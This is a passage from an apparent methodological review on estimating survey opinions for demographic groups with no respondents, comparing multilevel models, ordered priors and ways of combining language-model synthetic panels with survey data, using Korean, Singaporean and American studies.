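Suppose the age effect is −0.2 for people aged 45 to 54 and −0.8 for people aged 65 and over. These are the estimates for the missing group between them:

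| Prior | Where each age effect is centred | Estimate for ages 55 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Zero | 0 |
| Autoregressive | 0.8 times the effect of the next younger group | −0.49 |
| Random walk | The effect of the next younger group | −0.50 |

The value 0.8 is only an example, since the autoregressive model estimates this number from the survey.

The paper tested the three priors on simulated surveys with twelve age groups, in which support either rose with age or was highest or lowest in middle age. People over 60 made up 5% to 82% of a sample, compared with 33% in a representative sample. Both ordered priors reduced bias. When support was lowest in middle age, the random walk prior reduced the bias for middle-aged people by nearly ten percentage points in samples of 100 people with far too many older respondents.

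The benefit depended on having many levels. With three or six age groups, the paper found no significant difference between the priors. In a real survey of 24,387 Americans on same-sex marriage, analyzed with twelve age groups, the estimates differed noticeably only for the oldest group. Singapore has six age groups, so an ordered prior might add little there. In the Korean tournament, which had only seven age bands, the stronger multilevel model did better on unseen cells, but it also added an interaction, so the gain cannot be credited to the ordering alone.

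For an unseen combination of characteristics, the order of the age groups matters more for the deviations than for the age effects, because the survey already supplies a general effect for people aged 55 to 64. If Muslims aged 45 to 54 and Muslims aged 65 and over both deviate by +0.3, Muslims aged 55 to 64 probably do too, but the basic model predicts a deviation of zero for them. The paper suggests extending ordered priors to interactions but does not test this.

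Neighbouring age groups are not always alike. Tan and colleagues report that the most common answer on attending religious services is once a week among Singaporean men aged 16 to 24, but never among those aged 25 to 34. Part of this difference may be noise, since the younger group has only 84 men, but a model that forced neighbouring groups to have similar estimates would hide a real difference. A flexible prior lets the survey data determine how similar neighbouring groups are. In a related simulation with 52 areas of Massachusetts, a prior that linked adjacent areas gave nearly the same estimates as one that treated areas as independent when the areas had no geographical pattern.

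### Groups outside a source's range

A label can match the target group when the people behind it don't. Kim's synthetic panel of invented Koreans had a teenage cell, but the source of its personas included nobody under nineteen. Everyone in that cell was therefore nineteen, whereas the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19 years old and only 15.5% of them were nineteen. Kim compared the panel's estimates with three groups of real respondents:

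| Real respondents | Number of people | Average difference from the panel, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19 | 75 | 7.45 |
| Aged 10 to 19 | 484 | 11.84 |
| Aged 10 to 18 | 409 | 12.89 |

The panel came much closer to the people it represented. Real nineteen-year-olds also differed from younger teenagers by 11.79 points, so the survey's teenage cell mixed quite different people. The exact figure of 7.45 is uncertain because there were only 75 nineteen-year-olds, but the order of the three differences supports Kim's explanation.

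Kim's straight-line correction could not solve this problem. When Kim held out one teenage cell, he or she fitted the line to the remaining cells, where only the teenagers of the other sex had the same mismatch. The correction requires the panel's errors to be exchangeable given age, but the teenage errors had a cause that the other errors lacked.

The mismatch affected the result of the tournament. With samples of 50, removing the two teenage cells increased the corrected panel's lead over the basic multilevel model from 1.56 to 2.50 points, enough to win under the registered rule. Its lead over the stronger multilevel model was 1.03 points, which was not enough.

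Researchers can detect this failure before collecting any answers by comparing the ages in the source and the target. They can then redraw the age boundary or exclude the cell. The youngest group in the Singapore experiment has a similar mismatch. A language model told to answer as someone aged 16 to 24 may draw on text about teenagers, but the survey recruited no teenagers.

### Test cells that overlap with the margins

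Held-out cells are useful only if they resemble the groups that researchers later want to predict. Cells that make up most of a training margin do not. If a cell makes up a share q of a margin, the margin's opinion is q × cell + (1 − q) × rest, and so

cell − margin = (1 − q) × (cell − rest)

Suppose the people in a cell differ by 30 points from everyone else in the margin. Indian Hindus are 98% of all Hindus, so the gap between cell and margin would be only about half a point. Indian Muslims are 19% of Indians, so the gap would be 24 points. A new group that contributed nobody to the margin would differ from it by the full 30. A model's errors on cells that nearly match a margin are therefore almost no evidence of how well it would predict a new group.

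If this problem is present, accuracy rises with a cell's share of its margin. In Singapore, the fine-tuned models averaged 64.7% accuracy on combinations of ethnicity and religion, where most of the near-copies are, and 61.9% on each of the other two sets. But many of the near-copies are also large cells with more reliable labels, so overlap may not be the reason for the difference. Researchers can eliminate the overlap by removing a cell's respondents before calculating the training labels. If a cell is too large to remove, they can report its scores separately.

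### Restoring exchangeability with predictors

Most of these failures depend on what the model includes. In the example with religious attendance, the cells are not exchangeable in a model with only age and religion, because attendance predicts which way they deviate. Adding attendance to the model removes the pattern. The blog post that quotes Kempthorne makes the general point that hierarchical models turn questions about statistical method into questions about the subject. Kempthorne's knowledge of schools and their students was a reason to add that information to the model rather than to reject exchangeability.

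A statistician can add knowledge about types of cell to the model in the same way. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes *partial exchangeability*, which lets a statistician combine related but distinct sets of data in a hierarchical model. For example, a statistician could treat minority-religion cells as exchangeable with one another, do the same for majority-religion cells, and give each type its own average deviation.

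This is a good answer to the objection that cells differ, but it needs a predictor whose value is known for the empty cell. If the survey included no older Muslims, their rate of attendance has to come from a census, another survey or the mosques.

The predictor must also vary among the cells that do have respondents. Suppose a government gives a grant only to Muslims over 55, and the question is about trust in government. The grant might matter, but no cell in the survey received it, so the model cannot estimate its effect, and adding it as a predictor would not change the estimate for that group. The number of cells also limits the number of predictors, because with 27 noisy deviations the model can use only a few before it starts fitting noise.

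When no usable predictor exists, the statistician can still widen the range. If older Muslims might differ from other cells by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.4, combining this with a τ of 0.3 gives a total standard deviation of 0.5. The range from the deviation alone then grows from 13–33% to 9–42%. Interviews also become more valuable, because the weight on 35 respondents from the cell rises from 0.43 to 0.68.

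## Checking whether the language model's errors fall evenly across groups

Before it is fitted to survey answers, a multilevel model has no more information about one cell than another. A pretrained language model has already learned from text that contains far more about some groups than others, so its errors can differ between groups from the start. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn that language models often reflect the preferences of well-educated people who are active online, at the expense of rural, poor and elderly people.

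Uneven errors matter for unseen cells because fine-tuning carries corrections over from the seen groups. If a model's answers are one point too liberal for the seen groups but three points too liberal for an unseen cell, carrying over the one-point correction will leave two points of error in that cell.

### Who the models predicted best

Tan and colleagues report that before fine-tuning, their models were better at predicting groups that were young, male, Chinese or Christian. These advantages varied in size. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the groups defined by each characteristic, averaged over the seven models:

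| Characteristic | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women 44.5%, men 44.8% | Women 63.8%, men 65.8% |
| Ethnicity | Malays 41.1%, Indians 44.6% | Malays 60.9%, Chinese 66.6% |
| Age | 35–44 43.3%, 16–24 47.5% | 65 and over 61.5%, 25–34 66.3% |
| Religion | "Other" 42.7%, Protestants 50.7% | "Other" 61.5%, Protestants 66.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's performance differed greatly only by religion. It predicted men's values barely better than women's overall, although the gap was four points among people aged 25 to 34. It did slightly worse for Chinese people than for Indians on accuracy but better on NMAE. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap for religion and widened the other three.

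The contrasts are sharper among the unseen cells. Here are two of them:

| Measure | Malays aged 55–64 | Chinese aged 25–34 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 39.7% | 48.5% | 8.8 points |
| Accuracy after | 55.2% | 67.7% | 12.5 points |
| NMAE before | 0.313 | 0.239 | 0.074 |
| NMAE after | 0.215 | 0.145 | 0.070 |

The older Malays had the second-lowest starting accuracy of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity and gained the least from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models still gave the wrong modal answer for them on 45% of questions.

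### Why the two measures disagree

Tan and colleagues measured disparity in each stratum as the gap between the best and worst cells' scores, divided by the higher score. After fine-tuning, the average across strata and models fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy but rose from 0.280 to 0.336 for NMAE. Every training group had the same number of examples, so they conclude that balanced training data does not guarantee balanced results. They also conclude that fine-tuning can widen disparities that are not visible in accuracy.

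Much of this conflict comes from the division. Fine-tuning raises accuracy and lowers NMAE, so the divisor grows for accuracy and shrinks for NMAE. As a result, equal gains across groups make the model look fairer on accuracy but less fair on NMAE. For example, if two groups' accuracy rises from 40% and 50% to 60% and 70%, the range falls from 20% to 14%. If their errors fall from 0.30 and 0.24 to 0.20 and 0.14, the range rises from 20% to 30%.

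The published cell scores, averaged over the seven models, make it possible to calculate the gaps with and without the division:

| Stratum | Accuracy gap, in points | As a share of the best cell | NMAE gap | As a share of the worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age by ethnicity | 10.8 to 12.5 | 22% to 18% | 0.081 to 0.070 | 26% to 33% |
| Age by religion | 10.3 to 12.6 | 20% to 18% | 0.107 to 0.078 | 34% to 37% |
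| Ethnicity by religion | 6.1 to 4.9 | 12% to 7% | 0.043 to 0.034 | 15% to 19% |

Without the division, the result is nearly the reverse of the published one. The NMAE gap narrowed in all three strata, and the accuracy gap widened in two of them. Cells that started with a higher NMAE also tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.75 between starting NMAE and the size of the reduction across the 27 combinations of age and religion.

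The range also depends on average error in models not fine-tuned on the survey. Among the seven small models before fine-tuning, SEA-LION had the lowest average NMAE (0.222) and the largest range (0.353), while Sailor2 had the highest NMAE (0.332) and the smallest range (0.228). GPT-4.1's NMAE was lower still, at 0.182, and its range of 0.368 was wider than the average range after fine-tuning.

Both versions of the gap are correct, but they are useful for different questions. The typical error for older Malays was 1.3 times that for young Chinese people before training and 1.5 times afterwards, so the estimates for older Malays became relatively less reliable. A regulator who needs a figure for older Malays will care more that the error for that group fell by almost a third.

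### Even gains in American polls

The SubPOP experiment seems to contradict the Singapore result. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B helped all 22 training groups by similar amounts, closing between 38% (for Muslims) and 54% (for liberals) of the gap to a perfect prediction. They suggest this is because every group had the same number of training examples. But the Singapore groups also had equal numbers of examples, so equal numbers alone cannot explain the similar gains.

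The choice of measure accounts for much of the difference. When the Singapore range is applied to SubPOP's published distances, it rises from 0.29 to 0.43, a larger increase than in Singapore. However, Suh and colleagues subtracted each group's minimum distance, which comes from label noise, before calculating gains. With that subtraction, the range falls from 0.36 to 0.33. Noise does not shrink as a model improves, so it makes up a growing share of the measured error, especially in small groups.

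Simple subtraction probably removes too much, however. If a model's error and the sampling noise are independent and roughly normal, their squares add, not the errors themselves. For Muslims, the measured distance fell from 0.202 to 0.159, and the minimum was 0.089. Subtracting squares gives

√(0.202² − 0.089²) = 0.181 before, and √(0.159² − 0.089²) = 0.132 after

which is a reduction of 27% instead of 38%. For liberals, whose minimum was only 0.022, the figure changes less, from 54% to 49%. The gains are then clearly less even. Muslims and Hindus, two of the smallest groups, gained least under both calculations.

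The difference in results could also be real, because the two experiments used different kinds of training data and defined groups differently. Suh and colleagues trained on full answer distributions, which are less sensitive to a few respondents than modal answers, so their training data for small groups was less erratic than in Singapore. When they trained the same model on modal answers alone, its average distance on new questions fell only from 0.173 to 0.163, whereas training on full distributions reduced it to 0.106. They also defined each group by a single trait, so SubPOP has no equivalent of Malays aged 55 to 64.

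### Errors that change from topic to topic

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found that language models gave strongly biased answers on each topic. The answers varied little between groups, and the bias changed from one topic to the next with no apparent pattern. The researchers call this "machine bias", to distinguish it from a social bias that consistently favours the same groups. If a model were always too liberal about older Malays, researchers could measure that error once and subtract it, but a correction measured on one topic may not work on another when the bias changes this way.

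They used the four questions and 687 cells that da Silva and colleagues later reused. Most of the models' predictions were worse than those of a linear model that estimated each cell from the demographic characteristics of the others, and only slightly better than randomly shuffled survey answers. The distance between a cell's real answers and the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error between cells, and it mattered more than the cell's demographic characteristics in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

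A model that gives nearly the same answer for everyone will be accurate for whichever groups hold that opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* describes an extreme case. After correcting for the order of the answer options, it found that 43 models tended toward uniformly random answers, which made them appear to represent some groups better than others.

Suppose a model answers 5 for every group on two ten-point questions. Buddhists average 5 on both, while Muslims average 3 on one and 7 on the other. The model is right about Buddhists and two points off for Muslims on both questions, but its errors for Muslims average zero because one answer is too high and the other too low. A single adjustment for Muslims would therefore not make the errors smaller on average. The example also shows how machine bias can coexist with the Singapore results. NMAE ignores the direction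 of an error, so a group can have larger errors on average even if no single correction would reduce them.

Correcting such errors requires a separate adjustment for each group on each question. An unseen cell has no answers to calculate an adjustment from, so researchers have to estimate it from groups that share the cell's characteristics.

Four questions are weak evidence that bias varies randomly, and more recent results are mixed. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on whether vaccines are safe. On another question, groups differed less, and the most consistent pattern was larger errors for people aged 56 and over. Even on the vaccine question, six personal characteristics together explained 28% of the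 variation in Claude's errors but only 7% in GPT's, so an adjustment estimated from one model's errors may not suit another model.

Some errors are more stable, at least within one subject. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compared two models' predictions with reported votes in several American elections. In every election, both models underestimated Democratic support among men and among people with no more than a high school education, but their errors for racial groups changed between elections. So one adjustment per group could work for sex and education here. Overall accuracy would not have revealed these group errors, because Claude's error for the whole electorate never exceeded 3.1 points, while its errors for large groups reached 10.8.

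### Three explanations for uneven results

Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens biases from pretraining. Groups whose values match those biases, or whose members agree more with one another, may be "easier to learn". If so, the groups that a model already predicts well should gain most from fine-tuning.

The published scores give this explanation limited support. Men gained more accuracy than women, and Chinese people more than Malays. But Protestants, the religious group predicted most accurately before training, gained the least of the seven religions (16.0 points), and Hindus gained the most (20.4). The correlation between starting accuracy and gain is −0.50 across combinations of age and religion, and −0.12 across combinations of age and ethnicity. Chance alone would produce some negative correlation, since a combination that starts high by luck tends to gain less,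 but neither set shows the positive correlation expected if the explanation were right.

Label noise is a rival explanation, because a model can't reliably match labels that are partly accidental. After training, accuracy averaged 59.6% in the seven Malay and Indian cells defined by age, which have 37 to 56 respondents each, and 64.6% in the six Chinese cells, which have at least 113 each. Noise would produce lower accuracy in small cells, but every small cell in this stratum is Malay or Indian, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of cell size from that of ethnicity.

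Other cells show that noise cannot be the whole explanation. Chinese Buddhists, the largest test cell with 517 people, had the lowest final accuracy of any combination of ethnicity and religion, at 62.1%, while the 36 Indian Muslims scored 64.4%. Similarly, the 37 Malays aged 45 to 54 scored six points higher than the 46 Malays aged 55 to 64.

The remaining possibility is that the model's predictions lean toward the national majority's answers, which makes them less accurate for groups whose answers differ. This would explain the low scores of older Malays and Muslims, and Boelaert and colleagues found a similar pattern in models without fine-tuning. The explanation fits Indian Hindus less well, since this small minority had the largest gain of all 48 test cells. Their most common answers may be close to the national ones, but Tan and colleagues published the most common answers by group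 for only a few questions.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers with the survey data and the models' saved predictions could test for noise without new training. They would draw 46 people at random from the 252 Chinese respondents aged 25 to 34, recalculate the cell's modal answers, and score the existing predictions against them. Repeating this many times would show how accurate the models appear when the Chinese cell is as small as the older Malay cell. Noise would account for most of the 12.5-point gap if average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 57%, but very little of it if accuracy fell only to 66%.

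*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* uses a related test. Splitting racial groups by sex raised Claude's worst error for any group to between 14 and 18 points, depending on the election, but smaller groups produce larger errors by chance. The paper therefore shuffles the sex labels within each racial group 1,000 times, which keeps the group sizes the same, and recalculates the worst error each time. If the worst error with the real labels were larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that would be evidence of a real disparity.

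To test the common-answer explanation, researchers could split each cell's questions by whether the cell's modal answer matches the most common one among the training groups. Suppose the models were right on 75% of matching questions and 25% of the others, for both older Malays and young Chinese people. If 60% of questions matched for the older Malays and 85% for the young Chinese, overall accuracy would be 55% and 67.5%, a gap almost exactly as large as the one observed. The models would then score lower on older Malays only because fewer of that group's modal answers match the most common one.

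A gap that remained after both tests would be better evidence of a bias from pretraining. Researchers could then check whether a model fitted only to the survey is also less accurate for the same group. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) did this with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. In Chilean data, a Llama model was less accurate for women, but the random forest was similarly accurate for both sexes, so the paper attributes the gap to the language model rather than to women being harder to predict. However, the paper scored its random forest on the same people it was fitted to, which can make small groups look more predictable than they are. In Singapore, a multilevel model scored on held-out cells would be a fairer comparison.

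## Combining a language model with a multilevel model

A language model with uneven errors may still contain useful information about which groups differ. A statistician can add that information to a multilevel model instead of choosing one model over the other. The method of adding it strongly affects how much the estimate for an unseen cell improves.

Kim tried three ways with the two synthetic panels from the Korean tournament, holding out one cell at a time. The table gives the average error on the held-out cells, in percentage points:

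| Use of the panel | Gemini, 50 respondents | EXAONE, 50 respondents | Gemini, 800 respondents | EXAONE, 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for each cell | 13.65 | 14.42 | 13.65 | 14.43 |
| Panel with a correction | 10.08 | 9.52 | 8.23 | 7.88 |
| Covariate in the multilevel model | 8.33 | 10.26 | 3.66 | 4.46 |
| None (multilevel model alone) | 11.09 | 11.09 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

(The covariate figures for 800 respondents come from differences that Kim published.)

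### A prior for each cell

A prior is an estimate that a statistician starts with and then updates with new answers. Kim used the panel's share for each cell, p₀, as the prior. It takes the place of the common mean in the shrinkage formula:

(y + κ × p₀) / (n + κ)

The estimate treats the panel's share as if it came from κ respondents. For example, if 4 of a cell's 10 respondents use a service (y = 4, n = 10), the panel's share is 70%, and κ is 20, then the estimate is (4 + 14) / (10 + 20), or 60%.

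In an unseen cell, y and n are both zero, so the estimate is κ × p₀ / κ, which is p₀. Because κ cancels, no number of answers from other cells can change the estimate. This is why EXAONE's error was almost the same with 50 respondents (14.42 points) as with 800 (14.43 points).

The other cells do affect the uncertainty. The standard deviation for an unseen cell is the square root of p₀(1 − p₀) / (κ + 1), and κ rises if the panel is accurate in cells that have respondents. With p₀ at 30%, raising κ from 20 to 80 halves the standard deviation from 10 points to 5, but the estimate stays at 30%.

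When Kim used an accurate source, the previous year's survey, as the prior, the error on unseen cells also stayed fixed, at 3.67 points, the same as copying that survey's figures. A multilevel model instead centres its prior for an unseen cell on the sum of the cell's effects, and answers from other cells keep improving the estimates of those effects.

Fixed priors did have one advantage in small samples, where the largest error for any cell was 42.4 points with a panel as the prior and 49.5 with the multilevel model. An unlucky sample doesn't change a fixed prior, but a worse panel could have produced a larger error.

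### A correction for the panel's bias

Kim's straight-line correction can be written as:

estimate = panel's share − (a + b × age)

The correction did much better than the prior because a and b come from the cells with respondents, so those cells inform the estimate for the unseen cell.

Kim also applied a correction to the previous year's survey, where it did not always help. With 100 respondents, the correction raised the error from 3.67 points to 5.60, and with 800 it lowered the error only to 3.27. The correction is estimated from a small sample, so it adds noise.

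Suppose a source is too high by the same amount in every cell, and the estimated correction has a standard error of 5 points. If the source is 12 points too high, the correction reduces the typical error from 12 points to about 5. If the source is only 3 points too high, the correction raises the error from 3 to 5. Four times as many respondents would halve the standard error to 2.5, and the correction would then help slightly even with a 3-point bias. A correction is worthwhile when the source's bias is larger than the noise in estimating it and the unseen cell's bias fits the line.

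### A covariate in the regression

A covariate is an extra predictor in a regression. Kim added the panel's figures to the basic multilevel model:

logit(p) = intercept + sex effect + age effect + γ × (s − average s)

Here s is the logit of the panel's share for the cell, and the coefficient γ sets how much weight the panel gets. The model estimates γ from cells with respondents and applies it to the unseen cell, for which the panel also has a share. If γ is zero, the model is the same as before.

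With 50 respondents, the Gemini version had an error of 8.33 points, the lowest of any method in the tournament that did not use an earlier survey. It beat the basic multilevel model at every sample size under the registered rule, although by slightly less than one point with 800 respondents. It also beat the stronger multilevel model by 1.53 points with 50 respondents. The EXAONE version was 0.40 points worse than the stronger model, so the EXAONE panel added nothing beyond what an ordinary improvement to the regression could provide.

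These results are exploratory because Kim designed the covariate version after seeing the tournament's results. They also come from one survey of media use. In cells that had respondents, the Gemini panel reduced the error by 1.67 points with 50 respondents and by only 0.18 with 800.

### Why wrong levels can still help

A regression can use a panel whose figures are all wrong, as long as they are wrong in a regular way. In this invented example, the panel's logit is always 1 plus twice the true logit:

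| Cell | True share | Panel's share | Panel's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | −1.77 |
| B | 50% | 73% | 1.00 |
| C | 80% | 98% | 3.77 |
| D (no respondents) | 38% | 50% | 0 |

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct this panel, because it is 5 points too low for A and 23 too high for B. A regression on cells A, B and C would estimate the true logit as 0.5 times the panel's logit, minus 0.5. For cell D, this gives 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, or 38%, which is correct. Using the panel as a prior would have given 50% for D.

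Gemini's panel could be the worse of the two after correction but the better covariate because the two methods use the panel differently. The raw panels were about equally accurate, with errors of 13.7 and 14.4 points. The correction removes only the part of the error that is linear in age, so it keeps all other errors in the panel's percentages, including exaggerated differences between cells. Kim points out that the covariate version uses only the pattern of differences between cells and rescales it, and Gemini's pattern was apparently closer to the real one. Researchers should therefore test a panel in the way they plan to use it.

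The multilevel model for values in Singapore already has age and religion effects, which absorb most of what a language model's predictions imply about age and religion separately. γ therefore depends mainly on whether the predicted interactions between age and religion match the real ones. Suppose the language model puts older Muslims 0.6 lower on the logit scale than its own figures for older people and for Muslims imply. If γ is 0.5, the estimate for older Muslims moves from −1.3 to −1.6, or from 21% to 17%. If the language model's interactions in other cells are unrelated to the real ones, γ will be close to zero and the estimate will stay near 21%.

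A language model can make a prediction for any group that a prompt can describe, including older Muslims, for whom a census figure may not exist.

Small samples can make γ too large by chance, so Kim gave it a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. With this prior, a panel with no useful information raised the error by 0.06 to 0.31 points in simulations with at most 100 respondents. With a standard deviation of 1, it raised the error by 0.6 to 0.7 points. The covariate did not make the intervals more reliable. Even with no cells held out, the 95% intervals contained the survey's figure only 80% to 89% of the time.

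### Keeping a fine-tuned model from using the same answers twice

Kim's panels had no access to the Korean respondents' answers, but a language model fine-tuned on a survey is trained on the answers to it. This causes a problem if the language model's predictions become a covariate in a multilevel model of the same survey. Fine-tuning can reproduce the survey's sampling errors, so the predictions will match the survey better than they match the population. The multilevel model will then overestimate the predictions' reliability, setting γ too high and making its intervals too narrow.

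In the extreme case, a language model that memorised the answers of every seen cell would match those cells perfectly. The multilevel model would then rely heavily on the language model's prediction for the unseen cell, which might be worthless.

Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each cell with a version of the language model that had no answers from the cell's members. For the combinations of age and religion in Singapore, the steps would be:

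1. Divide the cells that have respondents into groups, so that no two cells in a group share an age range or a religion.
2. Remove one group's respondents, recalculate the training labels from everyone else, and fine-tune the language model on them.
3. Record the model's predictions for the removed cells.
4. Start again from the original language model for each of the other groups.
5. Fine-tune the original model once on all respondents, and record its prediction for the unseen cell.
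6. Fit the multilevel model to everyone's answers, using the recorded predictions as the covariate.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, used a similar procedure with conventional prediction models, but divided the respondents by person instead of by cell. That stops an individual's answer from counting twice, but the training data for each prediction would still include other members of the same cell. An unseen cell has no members in the training data, so γ would overstate how reliable the prediction for it is unless whole cells are removed.

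Wei and Zhu also warn that held-out predictions give correct uncertainty ranges only if the final model, trained on everyone, makes nearly the same predictions as the models trained on parts of the data. Fine-tuning the language model on an earlier survey with different respondents takes less computation, because it makes cross-fitting unnecessary.

### What poststratification can repair

Researchers can also weight a language model's answers by population, as in the last step of MRP. This weighting corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people, but it doesn't fix wrong answers within cells.

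Suppose 60% of a population is young, and that 50% of young people and 20% of old people agree with a statement. Overall agreement is then 38%. A language model overestimates agreement by 10 points in both groups, giving 60% and 30%. With equal numbers of young and old personas, its overall estimate is 45%. Weighting the personas to match the population raises the estimate to 48%, which is further from the truth, because having too few young personas had partly offset the model's overestimates.

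Poststratification is more useful when the sample consists of real but unrepresentative people. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, had GPT-4o read the posts of users of the social network X and infer their characteristics and voting intentions. Because X users are not typical voters, Cerina applied MRP to the inferred answers. The final poll before the 2024 American presidential election covered 1,054 users and correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia). GPT-4o's training had ended a year earlier, so it could not have memorised the results.

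Gordon and colleagues instead simulated the 996 real participants in their American survey. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that giving the model each participant's demographic profile tripled the error compared with asking it for the overall distribution. The simulated people tended to give stereotyped answers. Asking for a probability distribution for each person, instead of one answer, reduced the error by 35% to 48%. MRP did not reduce the remaining error. The simulated people had the same characteristics as the real participants, so the mix of people was probably not the main problem.

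*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In two tests, reweighting demographic personas raised the error slightly, from 0.098 to 0.103 and from 0.080 to 0.082. Adjusting how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options reduced the error to 0.070 and 0.037, respectively.

Gordon and colleagues also found that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most common answer. High accuracy in identifying the most common answer, which the Singapore experiment measured, therefore does not show that a model's percentages are accurate enough to average.

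### Correcting estimates with known totals

A statistician can sometimes correct an estimate by using a related quantity whose true value is known. Kim cites work by Marble and Clinton (2026), who calibrate MRP in this way. If a model underestimates a county's Democratic vote, it probably also underestimates support for policies popular with Democrats. Marble and Clinton model the vote and the policy opinions together and find the shift in logits that makes the estimated vote match the election result. They then move the policy estimate by

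correlation × (σ of the policy / σ of the vote) × shift in the vote

where each σ is the standard deviation of the county effects for that outcome. If the shift is 0.4, the correlation is 0.7 and the two standard deviations are equal, the policy estimate moves by 0.28.

In a test on the 2022 elections in Michigan, calibrating to the governor's race reduced the average county error for an abortion referendum from 7.0 points to 2.8. The method assumes that errors on different questions are correlated in the same way as the counties' opinions in the survey.

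Election results are available for counties but not for demographic cells such as older Muslims, so a similar correction for a cell would need a census figure or an administrative record on a related subject. The correlation should come from human answers. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found that simulated people's attitudes were much more closely correlated than real people's. Correlations estimated from simulated people would therefore tend to make the correction too large.

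### Correcting simulated answers with a few interviews

If a cell has even a few respondents, researchers can measure the language model's error there directly. *Prediction-powered inference* combines predictions for many people with interviews of a random sample of them:

estimate = λ × average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − λ × prediction) among those interviewed

Suppose a language model predicts 58% agreement in the whole group and 55% among the people interviewed, of whom 40% actually agree. The estimate is 58 + (40 − 55), or 43%, when λ is 1, and the interviewees' 40% when λ is 0. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

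In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average error of their four simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. With 100 human answers and the best λ, it fell to between 3% and 5%.

Most of this improvement probably came from the interviews, because the average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. On average, adding the simulated answers improved precision by the same amount as conducting 1% to 7% more interviews. The largest gain on any question was 14%.

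Krsteski and colleagues also considered how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, which must use different respondents. The error was smallest with about 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. A single correction for the whole population reduced the error in six of the seven groups they examined but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To estimate a particular cell, researchers need interviews from that cell or a model of how the error differs between cells.

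Conventional prediction models were more useful than language models in Wei and Zhu's test on 83 outcomes from two American surveys. If a predictor explains a share R² of the variation in answers, the corrected estimate from n interviews is about as precise as an uncorrected one from n / (1 − R²) interviews. An R² of 0.10 is therefore equivalent to about 11% more interviews. The conventional models, which were trained on survey data, gave an average gain equivalent to 7% to 12% more interviews, and the best language models gave less than 3%.

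*Beyond the Mean* (2026) favours fine-tuning instead. With a small pilot sample from a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, fine-tuning did better than prompting or correction on nearly all measures. But those measures included individual answers and the relations between characteristics and answers, whereas Krsteski and colleagues were estimating population averages. Correcting an average does not make the individual simulated answers more accurate.

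### Choosing a method

The best combination depends on what the survey has already measured:

| Situation | Method | Role of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The cell has respondents | Multilevel model | Optional covariate, mainly useful in very small samples |
| The cell has no respondents, but both margins do | Multilevel model with interactions | Covariate, if it reduces the error on held-out cells |
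| Nobody has the characteristic, such as a new country | Multilevel model with facts about the new group | Covariate, tested by holding out whole countries |
| Nobody has answered the question | Language model, then a multilevel model after the first interviews | Provisional estimate, then covariate |

If an earlier survey asked the same question and included people from the cell, Kim recommends starting with that survey's figure for the cell. Adding a small current sample was worthwhile only when it had at least about 400 respondents.

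The covariate has the best results so far for an unseen combination, but those results come from prompted panels in one country. A regulator should keep the covariate only if it improves on the multilevel model in a test on other held-out cells from the same survey.

Predictions for a new country depend more on the language model, and Kim did not test this situation. A value of γ that works for missing combinations may not work for a missing country, so researchers should estimate its benefit by removing whole countries from the data.

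A new question has no answers from which to estimate γ. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini, without training on the survey, predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 respondents. Across 133 questions, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between language models' average predictions and people's average answers, but the models were poor at predicting how individuals deviated from those averages. The first interviews should therefore cover a range of groups, so that a multilevel model can begin to estimate the differences between them.
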